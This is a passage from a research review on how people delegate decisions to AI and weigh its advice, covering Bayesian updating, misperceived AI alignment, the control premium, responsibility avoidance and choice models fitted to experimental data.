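The beliefs in this experiment are about the face, but they indirectly show how much weight people give the AI. The AI announced "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not. By Bayes' rule, this announcement should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 82.5/30, or 2.75. A participant who starts at 45% should therefore move to 69%. On average, participants who started between 40% and 50% moved up by only about 8 points.

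Participants reacted too little to the AI when they were unsure and too much when it contradicted a firm belief. Those who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less started at 2.5% on average. An "Over 21" announcement from the AI should have raised that average to about 7%, but it rose to 32%.

This standard assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's. The large jumps may also be more sensible than they look. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, so many who said 2.5% had little reason to be so certain, and the AI's disagreement may have reminded them of that.

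Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule describes the average pattern better than a version of Bayes' rule that allows for common biases. Under this rule, an "Over 21" announcement leaves beliefs of 68% or above unchanged and moves lower beliefs 41% of the way towards 68%, so a belief of 20% rises to about 40%. The rule's mean squared error was 0.033 on answers the researchers had set aside for testing, compared with 0.040 for the Bayesian version. The rule also helps explain why participants left their belief unchanged in 79% of cases. However, the Bayesian version fitted 38% of the participants better.

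Telling people how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they used its advice. Afterwards, participants who had been told the figure of 76% put the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, and the others put it at 67%. Individual beliefs did matter. On average, people moved 34% of the distance from their first answer to the AI's advice. Those who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher moved about 3 percentage points further, and those who were ten points more confident in their own first answers moved about 3 percentage points less. The two beliefs therefore affect adoption of advice in the same directions as they affect delegation. Participants gave these ratings at the end, though, so some people may have inferred their opinion of the AI from how often they had followed it.

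The experiment also provides some evidence of how people respond after the AI seems to make an obvious mistake. Participants received no feedback, so they could judge whether the AI was wrong only by their own beliefs. Kovach and colleagues found 3,122 cases where the AI contradicted a belief of at most 10% or at least 90% and the participant, who had changed a belief at least once before, moved by no more than five points. On the next face, participants changed their belief 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% at other times.

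Once the researchers controlled for the participant, the round, the starting belief and the recommendation, one bad recommendation was associated with a drop of only 0.7 percentage points in people's willingness to listen, which could be chance (p = 0.184). The uncontrolled comparison suggested that willingness halved, but people who rarely change their minds produce more of these cases and would be unlikely to change their minds on the next face anyway. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, the people who avoided an algorithm after an error had seen the correct answers and knew the algorithm had been wrong.

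### Expecting the AI to choose as a person would

Some decisions, such as how much to invest in a risky fund or give to charity, have no correct answer because they depend on what a person wants. To decide whether to delegate one, she needs to estimate how likely the AI is to choose what she would have chosen. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) shows that people greatly overestimate how similar an AI's choices are to human choices, and also overestimate how similar those choices are to their own.

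Their model starts from the average person's preferred choice in a problem, *m*. The AI chooses *m* + *b*, where *b* is its bias relative to the average person. Someone whose own preferred choice is *x* expects the AI to choose

*m* + ρ(*x* − *m*) + *rb*.

A person with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. If *r* is below 1, she underestimates how much the AI differs from people in general, which He and colleagues call anthropomorphic projection. If ρ is above 0, she expects the AI to share her personal tastes, which they call self-projection.

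In January 2025, 300 participants made nine choices involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy. They then predicted what an AI would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for predictions close to the average choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The table gives five of the nine problems, with the estimate of ρ in the last column.

| Problem | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice | Self-projection |
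|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100** | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.35 |
| **Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake** | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.44 |
| **Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of 3 times the stake** | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.37 |
| **Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma** | 57.3% | 51.2% | 10.1% | 0.15 |
| **Guess at two thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100** | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.40 |

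GPT-4o gave a stranger about 22 tokens more than people did, but participants expected it to give only about 4 more, so *r* is roughly 0.2. Participants who gave ten tokens more than average also expected the AI to give 3.5 more. Across the nine problems, He and colleagues put *r* between 0.08 and 0.20. Their measure uses only distances, so it doesn't show that participants expected GPT-4o to bet more than people on the bet with a 35% chance, when it actually bet less.

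To check whether participants were only repeating their own remembered choices, the researchers also asked them how much the AI would give away out of 200 tokens, a problem they had not faced themselves. Those who had been generous in the other giving problems expected more generosity from the AI here too, while choices about risk were much weaker predictors of their answers. Participants therefore seem to have projected their general generosity onto the AI, as well as the particular numbers they had chosen.

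Experience with AI did not noticeably reduce self-projection. Another 300 participants, who predicted other people's choices, projected themselves to a similar extent, so self-projection is not specific to AI. A newer model might choose more as people expect, which would reduce anthropomorphic projection. It would not remove self-projection, because people with different tastes would still predict different choices from the same model, and they can't all be right.

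He and colleagues use the model to work out what happens when people can delegate. The loss from a decision is the squared distance between what is chosen and what the person would have wanted with full knowledge of the problem. She can pay an effort cost *c* to learn the details and choose perfectly, choose without learning them for an average loss of *D*, or delegate. If the AI's bias averages out to zero across problems, she delegates when

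*r*²*B* + (1 − ρ)²*t*² < min(*c*, *D*),

where *B* is the average squared bias and *t* is how far her tastes are from the average. The true expected loss from delegating is *B* + *t*².

Suppose *B* = 4, *t* = 2, *c* = 3 and *D* = 10. A person's actual loss from delegating is 8, so she should spend 3 on investigating the problem. But if *r* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4, she expects to lose only 0.16 + 1.44 = 1.6 by delegating, so she delegates.

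A more accurate AI can make such a person worse off. Suppose she has average tastes, *r* is 0.5 and *D* is 1. If an AI is always off by 2.1, she thinks it is off by 1.05, expects a loss of 1.10 from delegating and doesn't delegate. If developers reduce the bias to 1.9, she expects a loss of 0.90 and delegates whenever she would lose more than that by learning the details. Her real loss is then 3.61, but it would have been 1 if she had chosen without looking.

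These consequences follow from the model. The participants predicted what the AI would choose but could not delegate to it, so the experiment doesn't show how much projection changes what people delegate.

### Knowing which cases to keep

A person can know exactly how accurate she and the AI are overall and still delegate the wrong cases. Suppose half of a radiologist's scans are easy for her and half are hard. She reads 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI reads 80% of each kind correctly. If she keeps the easy scans and delegates the hard ones, together they read 85% of all scans correctly. If she can't tell them apart and delegates half at random, they read 77.5% correctly, which is worse than delegating everything. To do better than the AI alone, she has to sort more than two thirds of the scans correctly into easy and hard.

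Fügener and colleagues blame this kind of poor self-knowledge for the failure of human delegation in their classification experiments. Participants were willing to use the AI and tried to delegate sensibly, but they misjudged their own abilities and so handed over the wrong images. Such misjudgment is harder to correct than reluctance to use an AI, because people don't notice it.

The farming experiment suggests that people need some grasp of a task before they can judge how well they do it. For the easy crop, where participants had a rule to follow, the ones who delegated less to an erring AI were those who could outperform it. For the hard crop, participants delegated less to the erring AI however good their own predictions were. Erlei and colleagues conclude that lay people may be less tolerant of an AI that makes visible errors but is more accurate than they are.

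In the delegation experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, people and the AI did better together when participants had information about the AI and the task. The effect on what participants delegated depended on the kind of information they had.

Another approach is to change people's self-confidence directly. If the relationship that Biswas and colleagues found is causal, lowering someone's self-confidence by 30 points would multiply their odds of delegating by about 1.6. But making the radiologist less confident about every scan would not help her choose which ones to delegate. At best, she would go from reading every scan herself, with 75% right, to delegating every scan, with 80% right. Reaching 85% requires lowering her confidence on only the hard scans, which first have to be identified, perhaps with a model that estimates her accuracy from her past readings.

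### When the AI sometimes gives no advice

Developers can also build an AI to abstain, or withhold advice, on some cases, such as those where it is likely to be wrong. If this works, the remaining advice is more accurate, and people who understand this should be more willing to accept it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to abstention itself, while holding the quality of the advice constant.

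The analysis covered 455 participants, who each made eight decisions about personal finance. Every question had two good answers, and the others were clearly worse. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their mind. One group learned at the start that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful. On two randomly chosen decisions from the middle four, this group saw the message "No advice available." The other group received advice every time. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good answer other than the one the participant had chosen, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to it.

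| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-rated experts (top 30%)** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made people who considered themselves financially skilled more receptive to the advice they did get. Receptiveness fell slightly among the others, which could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant (p = 0.016). People's perception of their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but the accuracy of their first answers did not.

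Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign in participants' confidence ratings that abstention made experts think better of the AI or less of themselves. They point instead to the mental effort of weighing the AI's advice against one's own view, which is similar to the time required in Lehner and colleagues' argument. Experts in the abstention group rated this effort at 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 for experts who always got advice, while the other participants rated it at 2.8 in both groups. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed among experts, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

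One possible explanation is that experts in the comparison group tired of being second-guessed, rather than of constant advice. On two of the middle decisions, the AI told participants in this group to switch to the other good answer even if the one they had chosen was just as good. Wolczynski and colleagues found that experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, which counts against this explanation, although there were only 115 experts across both groups.

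The advice in the experiment was also always sound, so accepting more of it could not do any harm. With an AI that is sometimes wrong, the same increase could mean that experts accept more correct suggestions, more wrong ones, or both.

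## Motives other than accuracy

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues showed that beliefs about accuracy leave much of the choice unexplained. Some of the remaining variation is random, but people may also care about who makes a decision, independently of whether it is right.

The threshold rule can include such motives as extra payoffs. Suppose the radiologist gains *k* from making a decision herself, and that delegating relieves her of a burden *m*, the discomfort of being responsible for the outcome. With effort λ and the penalty β as before, she should accept the AI's answer when

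*p* ≥ *a* + (*k* − λ − *m*)/(1 + β).

If she is right 90% of the time, λ is 0.5 and β is 1, her threshold without the new motives is 0.65. A value of control of 0.3 raises it to 0.80, and a burden of 0.2 then lowers it to 0.70. The two motives should respond to different circumstances, which helps researchers separate them. Control should matter regardless of whether an AI or a colleague takes over, while responsibility should matter more when a decision has real consequences. The motives may also differ between people. A choice model can allow for this by giving each person a constant that raises or lowers their tendency to delegate in every case.

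### Paying to stay in control

Economists use the term "control premium" for the money people give up to keep control. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) measured it with bets on a quiz. Each participant chose between winning $20 if she answered one question correctly and winning $20 if a partner answered another one correctly. She had already estimated both chances, so the researchers knew which bet she thought was better. People who wanted only the money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices, based on these estimates. Participants did so in 64.9%, and on average they gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected winnings.

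In the 2012 working version of the paper, Owens and colleagues put the average premium at $0.62 to $1.19 per choice. With a $20 prize, the average participant therefore bet on herself until her partner was about 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to be right. A fixed bonus describes this behaviour well, as over 80% of participants bet on themselves whenever the expected loss was below a personal limit. The most common limit was zero, but more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some would pay to avoid control. In a choice model, *k* should therefore vary between people and be negative for some.

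In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) compared human and AI delegates in two laboratory experiments with monetary incentives, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the delegates performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that people's reluctance to delegate may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to decide for themselves.

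Overconfidence could also contribute. Someone told that a delegate usually does better can still believe she is an exception. If the radiologist keeps a scan that the AI would read better, her choice alone doesn't show whether she overrates herself or likes to decide. Owens and colleagues asked for estimates first for this reason.

### What is left of algorithm aversion

Researchers usually call the reluctance to use a better algorithm "algorithm aversion". Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 for their finding that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still outperformed humans. Logg and colleagues later found the opposite effect, "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from other people. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the conflict between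 these findings to differences between tasks, since people rely less on algorithms for tasks they consider subjective.

The two findings also come from different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond to an algorithm's mistakes, and Logg and colleagues compared algorithms with human advisers. People can prefer an algorithm to another person and still prefer their own judgement to both, as many participants did in the hiring and forecasting experiments.

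A later experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also suggests that control matters. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* recounts that people who were unwilling to use a far better algorithm would use it if they could slightly change its result. A small change makes the result partly their own, even though it can't correct a large error.

"Algorithm aversion" covers at least three things that a choice model should separate. People may value control, which makes them reluctant to use any delegate. They may like or dislike AI in particular, and there is evidence of both. They may also lower their estimate of *p* after seeing an error, a change in belief that could be justified.

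### Handing over responsibility

*When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?* (Dykstra, Exley and Niederle, 2022) reports a large experiment in which people gave up a choice more readily when they were less sure what they would choose. Additional results suggested that they did so to avoid making the decision.

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied this motive in two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a moral decision. They could direct $5 to a mosquito net for one child or $7 to vitamin A supplements for seven children, and the researchers paid out one donation in ten. They could also delegate the decision without learning the result. For some participants the delegate was an AI, and for others it was another participant, whose own choice would count twice. In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In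 the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

Hüholt and Szech made the donation hypothetical for some participants in the second experiment to test whether people were avoiding responsibility. The table shows how many delegated.

| | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegate is an AI** | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| **Delegate is a human** | 15.9% | 20.7% |

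A real donation should increase the burden *m* and so lead to more delegation. Delegation to the AI rose by about 4 percentage points, but delegation to a human fell by about 5. So the relief people get from delegating must depend on who takes over, or some other motive must affect the choice.

Hüholt and Szech argue that people persuade themselves that an AI is good at moral decisions, which lets them delegate without guilt. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a human instead rated the AI at 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned participants at random, so differences in prior opinions of AI are unlikely to explain the result. But the effect is small, and a real donation may have made people think harder about what the AI could do.

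The reasons participants gave in the first experiment suggest that more people delegated to the AI than to a human mainly because they thought it would choose well, not because they wanted to hand over responsibility. The published percentages imply that 68 people delegated to the AI, of whom 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility and 30 said the AI would decide better. Of the 27 who delegated to a human, 12 mentioned responsibility and only one expected a better decision. The belief that the AI would decide better may be self-serving, but in a choice model it would appear as a higher *p*, not a larger *m*.

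These results may conflict less than they seem to with surveys in which people oppose AI in moral matters. Bigman and Gray reported in 2018 that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the outcome was good. About 70% of the participants who could delegate a real donation to the AI kept the decision, as the surveys would predict. The human delegate was also an unknown participant, not a doctor or a judge. The experiments show that people may accept an AI's help with a hard decision of their own even if they would object to it as observers. In the second experiment, 41.0% of participants who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy.

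Responsibility can also discourage people from using an AI. If errors accepted from the AI are harder to defend than a clinician's own, as in Lehner and Yeo's hospital example, delegating adds to the clinician's burden and *m* is negative.

### Differences between people

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, observed how much people differ when they can choose between using an AI assistant and doing the work themselves. They had 73 students complete 16 tasks in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. Fifty had a chat assistant that could carry out the tasks. The researchers let 25 of these students use it as they liked and told the other 25 to rely on it as much as possible.

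Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variance in how many messages the students sent to the assistant. If a personal constant explained half the variance in a standard logistic choice model, someone one standard deviation above the average would have about six times the average person's odds of delegating. That person would delegate about 60% of tasks if the average person delegated 20%. Even instructing students to rely on the assistant raised its use only modestly, and large differences between them remained.

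The riskiness of an operation had no significant effect on how often students used the assistant. Dizon and colleagues had expected less use for operations that could damage or destroy data. Students sent an average of 0.39 messages per task when reading or deleting records, 0.35 when creating them and 0.25 when updating them (p = 0.086). The researchers call this result inconclusive, because people may respond to risk by using an assistant more carefully rather than less often. Deleting a record in an application built for an experiment also does little harm.

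Each student took part in only one session, so the differences may not last. A student who found the assistant useful early on may have kept using it, and would then look the same as one who generally likes to delegate. Dizon and colleagues suggest that a general tendency to trust machines explains the differences, but they did not measure that tendency.

In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured buck-passing, the habit of leaving decisions to others, using a questionnaire with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." In an online experiment, 810 volunteers judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, and could ask to see an answer from ChatGPT. People who scored high on buck-passing asked to see it for 33% of the statements, and people who scored low for 25%. After the researchers controlled for age, education,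 knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the relationship was only marginally significant.

Asking to see an answer isn't delegation, and the evidence that buck-passers relied more on the AI comes only from their own reports.

Buck-passing and the two other decision-making styles that Mei and colleagues measured by questionnaire accounted for only 0.6% of the variance in whether people asked for the AI's answer. Adding a constant for each person and each statement raised this to 47%. People therefore seem to differ a great deal in how they use AI, but a developer would probably learn more about a user from her past choices than from a personality test.

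### What people say they want to keep

People may also want to do a task themselves because they enjoy it or find it meaningful. This motive would add to *k* only for some tasks. Most of the evidence comes from surveys on task delegability, which ask people how much of a task they would want an AI to do.

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), an early survey, collected about ten responses on each of 100 tasks. Respondents generally wanted to lead with an AI assisting, and on average they did not prefer full automation for any task. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI, and did not correlate significantly with the task's risk or people's motivation to do it. *If AI can do it, it should*, a later survey of 17 science and technology students, found them more open to full automation, though they still resisted delegating personal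 and socially meaningful tasks.

Wheeler and colleagues published a larger survey, of 289 US adults who had used AI, in November 2026. Each respondent considered nine of 45 scenarios in areas such as travel, finance and mental health. They imagined an AI that could do the whole task and rated how much of the task they would want the AI to do, from 0 (nothing) to 4 (everything). The average was highest for travel, at 2.40, and lowest for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51. Across all scenarios, 15% of answers were "everything" and 16% were "nothing".

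People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. With the other measured factors held constant, someone who was extremely worried wanted about 0.3 points less automation than someone who was not worried at all, while someone who trusted the AI completely wanted about 1.9 points more than someone who did not trust it at all. Both figures come from correlations between answers in the same survey, so they don't show that raising trust would increase delegation by that much.

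Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would want the AI to do the task. About 66% of the answers described help or collaboration and 48% described the AI acting by itself, with 26% describing both. The researchers call this preference "bounded autonomy", meaning that the AI does much of the work and the person stays involved or makes the final decision. However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or overrule the AI's work. People may care less about keeping the final say than the term suggests, or they may have taken it for granted.

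Survey respondents trusted human workers more than AI agents (3.41 against 3.02 out of 5), but participants in the incentivised experiments delegated more to an AI than to a human. The comparison is imperfect because the survey was about health, so respondents probably imagined the human worker as a professional. The survey also left out the burden of making the decision, a burden that may have led some participants in the donation experiments to delegate.

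What people say about risk may also differ from what they do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said that how carefully they checked an AI's work depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. But *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found no significant difference in reliance when the stakes were higher, and participants with more at stake tended to follow wrong advice more often. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. These experiments do not support a general rule that people rely on AI less when the stakes are higher.

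### Advisers that share a person's values

When a decision has no correct answer, an adviser can show that it shares a person's values through the option it recommends or the reasons it gives, and the two may conflict. For example, an adviser might tell someone who puts family first to turn down a promotion because a better offer will come later, or to accept it because the money will support her children.

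*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, also from November 2026, tested which kind of agreement people prefer. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and chose which adviser they would want to ask.

| The adviser agrees with the participant's values on | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| **The reasons only** | 40% |
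| **Both the reasons and the recommendation** | 31% |
| **The recommendation only** | 29% |

People's apparent preference for an adviser who argues from their own values for the opposite conclusion is hard to interpret. Two of the three advisers always recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and together they received 60% of the choices. People who wanted to hear that option recommended had to divide their choices between these two. The third adviser may also have stood out because it was the only one to recommend the other option. And the questionnaire identified the option that a person's values favoured, which was not necessarily the one she would have chosen.

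Participants then considered new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job applicants, without seeing what the advisers would do. They no longer preferred the adviser who shared only their reasons, and none of the three advisers was clearly ahead. They chose "none of them" 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. Both figures cover the same six tasks, so the adviser's role is a likely cause of the difference. The figure for drafting messages, which involved other situations, was 27%.

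All of these choices were hypothetical, and even then people did not always let an adviser who shared their values act for them. *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes a lottery experiment with a similar result. Most participants were willing from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised their expected winnings, but clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to choose as they would, based on their past choices. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason. People may find it easier to trust an algorithm with a simple, known goal than one meant to match their preferences.

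## Choice models fitted to experimental data

People's choices change more gradually than the threshold rule predicts, so a choice model gives a probability of adoption for each case. Researchers estimate the model's parameters by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Sometimes quite different values make those choices equally probable, so the data can't identify the parameters. A model can then predict well even if it describes people's thinking incorrectly.

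Most of these methods date from 2022 to 2024, and later studies have refitted some of them to other tasks.

### Utility and selection

Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, modelled the choice in two parts. The utility part assigns a value to accepting and to rejecting the AI's answer, and the selection part turns those values into the probability of each option. They defined several versions of each part and looked for the combination that best predicted people's choices.

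Their participants judged whether loan applicants would default. This is a yes-or-no question, so rejecting the AI's answer means giving the opposite one, and the model has no term for effort. A correct decision earns 1 and an error costs β. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the utilities are

Accept: (1 + β)*p* − β

Reject: 1 − (1 + β)*p*

Accepting is better whenever *p* is above 50%. The AI's confidence in its own answer is never below 50%, so someone who considered only that confidence would never have a reason to reject the answer.

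One reason people might still hesitate comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. It holds that people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Wang and colleagues used the weighting function

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, people take probabilities at face value. A smaller *k* pulls the probabilities they perceive towards 50%, and a larger one pushes them towards 0 or 100%. With *k* = 0.63, people treat 90% as about 80%. The better-known formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 raises the denominator to the power 1/*k*. With the same *k*, it turns 90% into about 73%, so a value of *k* estimated with one formula can't be used in the other.

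For the selection part, the most common version is the logistic choice rule, a standard tool in economics:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ × (utility of accepting − utility of rejecting))).

The parameter δ measures how sensitive people are to the difference in utility. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always take the better option.

Suppose the AI is 90% confident that an applicant will repay, and an error loses twice what a correct answer earns (β = 2). With *k* = 0.63, a participant treats the 90% as 80%. Accepting is then worth 3 × 0.80 − 2 = 0.40 and rejecting is worth 1 − 3 × 0.80 = −1.40, a difference of 1.80. If δ is 1, she accepts with probability 86%. Without the distortion, that probability would be 92%.

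Wang and colleagues then added the person's own view of the applicant. Her probability of accepting rises when she agrees with the AI and falls when she disagrees, and the change is larger the surer she is. If being 75% sure of her own answer shifts the exponent by 1, her probability of accepting is 94% when she agrees and 69% when she disagrees. In the best-fitting version, her own view also enters the utility part. She discounts both her own confidence and the AI's, then combines them as if they were independent evidence.

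The data came from 404 online workers who each judged 40 loans with the AI's advice on the screen and received no feedback. For 190 of them, an error lost them half of what a correct answer earned, and for the other 214 it lost them twice what a correct answer earned. None of them judged the loans unaided, so the researchers had 211 other people judge a different set of loans alone and trained a neural network on their answers to predict what an average person would think of each loan. This network is a simple learned decision proxy, a model that stands in for a person's unaided decision. In cross-validation it predicted the average person's answer correctly 78% of the time.

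Wang and colleagues tested the choice models on participants whose data they left out of the fitting. Models that used only the AI's confidence predicted worse than an ordinary logistic regression on the loan's features and the AI's output. Adding the person's own judgement improved the predictions, and the best combination matched the regression. The psychological theory therefore didn't improve prediction, so its value depends on what researchers can learn from the parameters.

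The fitted parameters are less informative than they seem because some of them can't be estimated separately. Wang and colleagues estimated *k* at 1.99 when errors had minor consequences and 0.63 when they had serious ones, and concluded that people distort probabilities in opposite ways in the two situations. But the best model also contains a discounting parameter, γ. The weighting function multiplies the log odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) by *k*, and the discounting multiplies them by γ, so only the product of the two affects the predictions. A *k* of 1.99 with a γ of 0.3 predicts the same choices as a *k* of 0.597 with no discounting. Similarly, only the sum of the two parameters that adjust for agreement affects the predictions. Choices can therefore identify at most three quantities from the model's five free parameters.

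Wang and colleagues also compared people's final belief in the AI's answer, which doesn't depend on how the effect is divided between *k* and γ. When the penalty was higher, that belief was lower for most combinations of AI and human confidence, and people relied more on their own judgement.

Later evidence supports the role of self-confidence more directly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials, from 27 participants, in which the participant's first answer to a visual puzzle differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was at its lowest level and 35.9% of the time when it was at its highest. They rated their own confidence, whereas Wang and colleagues had to assume that everyone felt as sure about a loan as the average person would.

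### Inferring reliance without an unaided decision

A proxy trained on other people can't show how skilled a particular participant is. Tejeda and colleagues could estimate each participant's skill in their image experiment because participants also judged some images without the AI. Each of the four blocks contained 48 images with advice and 16 without. The researchers shuffled the images for each participant, so a typical image had 15 answers without advice and 45 with it.

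Their model starts with a formula from the scoring of exams. The probability θ that a person classifies an image correctly alone follows from

ln(θ / (1 − θ)) = *sa* − *d*,

where *a* is the person's ability, *d* is the image's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the image separates skilled people from unskilled ones. The trials without advice provide estimates of all three. Someone with an ability of 1, facing an image with *s* = 1 and *d* = 0.6, has a 60% chance of being right.

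The model then assumes that a person who disagrees with the AI switches to its answer with probability α and otherwise keeps her own. When the AI is right, her chance of being right is

θ + (1 − θ)α.

If she is right on 76% of images like this one when she sees correct advice, α must be 0.16/0.40, or 40%. Without the control trials, 76% would also fit someone who is right 76% of the time alone and never switches, or someone who is right 52% of the time alone and switches in half the cases where she disagrees. Even with the control trials, we can estimate only how often she switches, not whether she switched on a particular image.

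Tejeda and colleagues estimated α separately for three levels of the person's confidence, four levels of the AI's confidence and three AIs. People switched most readily when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they followed the more accurate AIs more. The researchers generated random policies for when to switch and calculated how accurate each would have been. The average participant's policy was more accurate than 97%, 87% and 92% of the random policies for the three AIs, respectively.

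The model could overestimate reliance on wrong advice because it assumes that people who err alone are equally likely to choose any of the 15 wrong categories. If a distorted truck looks like a car to both the AI and the participants, many participants will choose "car" without any help. The assumption implies that only one in 15 of their unaided errors would match the AI's, so the model counts any matches beyond that as reliance.

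Tejeda and colleagues tested the model by leaving out a tenth of each participant's trials at a time and predicting them from the rest. The model reproduced how accuracy changed with image distortion but somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a simpler version of the same idea when different people work with and without the AI. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI's answer to a case and 24% of the advised group do, the inferred acceptance rate is 16/40, or 40%. This requires no model of ability or difficulty, but it gives the rate for a group, not for a person. The rate can also be negative by chance when few people judged a case. The paper replaces negative rates with zero, which makes the average too high if they were only noise.

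### Whether advice moves people, and how far

When people give their answers on a scale, the usual measure is the weight of advice, but different behaviour can produce the same average. An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way to the advice, or that 30% of people adopt it completely and the rest ignore it. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) proposed a model that separates the two. A person first either responds to the advice or doesn't (the activation stage), and those who respond then decide how far to move (the integration stage). In the face-age experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people usually didn't move at all, which suggests that the distinction matters.

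In the main experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, 436 people in the United States each worked on one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm or guessing incomes. They answered first and then saw advice labelled as coming from an AI or from people. The advice was the same under both labels, and the researchers told everyone that its source was 80% accurate. They counted a person as activated if she moved her answer by at least 3.5% of the scale, the width of the slider's knob.

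Vodrahalli and colleagues found that how often participants changed their answers depended on whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or from people. On the painting task, participants changed 52.3% of answers after "AI" advice and 46.0% after advice from "people". The city and income tasks showed similar gaps, but on the sarcasm task participants changed fewer answers after "AI" advice (34.0%) than after advice from "people" (39.8%). Sarcasm was also the only task at which participants generally expected people to do better than an AI. When participants did change an answer, the size of the change did not differ significantly between the two labels.

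They then fitted two regressions, each with a constant for every person and every item. In the activation regression, an increase of one standard deviation in a person's confidence in their first answer multiplied the odds of moving by 0.56. The same increase in the confidence attached to the advice multiplied the odds by 1.24, and the same increase in the person's belief that the source of the advice was better at the task multiplied them by 1.28. That belief had no detectable effect in the integration regression.

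The estimates for agreement are harder to interpret. People whose first answer agreed with the advice were much less likely to move, but some were already more than 96.5% sure and so could not move up by another 3.5%. Vodrahalli and colleagues also conclude that agreement leads to larger changes. However, they count movement towards the original answer as positive and away from it as negative, so agreement would get a positive coefficient even if people moved equally far in both directions.

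Refitting the model to data from about 200 people in the UK and 200 in Asia gave broadly similar results for confidence and agreement. The effect of prior belief was less stable. On the painting task, its coefficient was about zero when the researchers told people the advice was 65% accurate, positive when they said 80%, and negative when they said 95%.

They also asked 37 dermatologists whether to biopsy skin lesions, using advice from a real AI. The dermatologists revised their answers about 30% of the time however the advice was labelled, and the more experienced ones did so less often. The estimated effect of prior belief was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers re-estimated the coefficients in each of these checks, so the checks show whether the same factors matter elsewhere, not how well the original model predicts new choices.

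### Advice that changes what people look at

The models so far treat the AI's answer as something a person weighs against her own. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, instead suppose that advice changes how much weight she gives to the facts of the case. Their participants judged whether a patient had diabetes from six features, such as age and blood glucose. Alone, a person says "diabetes" with probability

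1 / (1 + e^(−**w** · **x**)),

where **x** lists the patient's features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and **w** lists the weights she gives them. When the AI gives its answer with confidence *c*, her weights become **w** + *c***d** if it says "diabetes" and **w** − *c***d** if it says "no diabetes". The vector **d** describes how strongly advice affects her, and its entries are negative for someone inclined to do the opposite of what the AI recommends.

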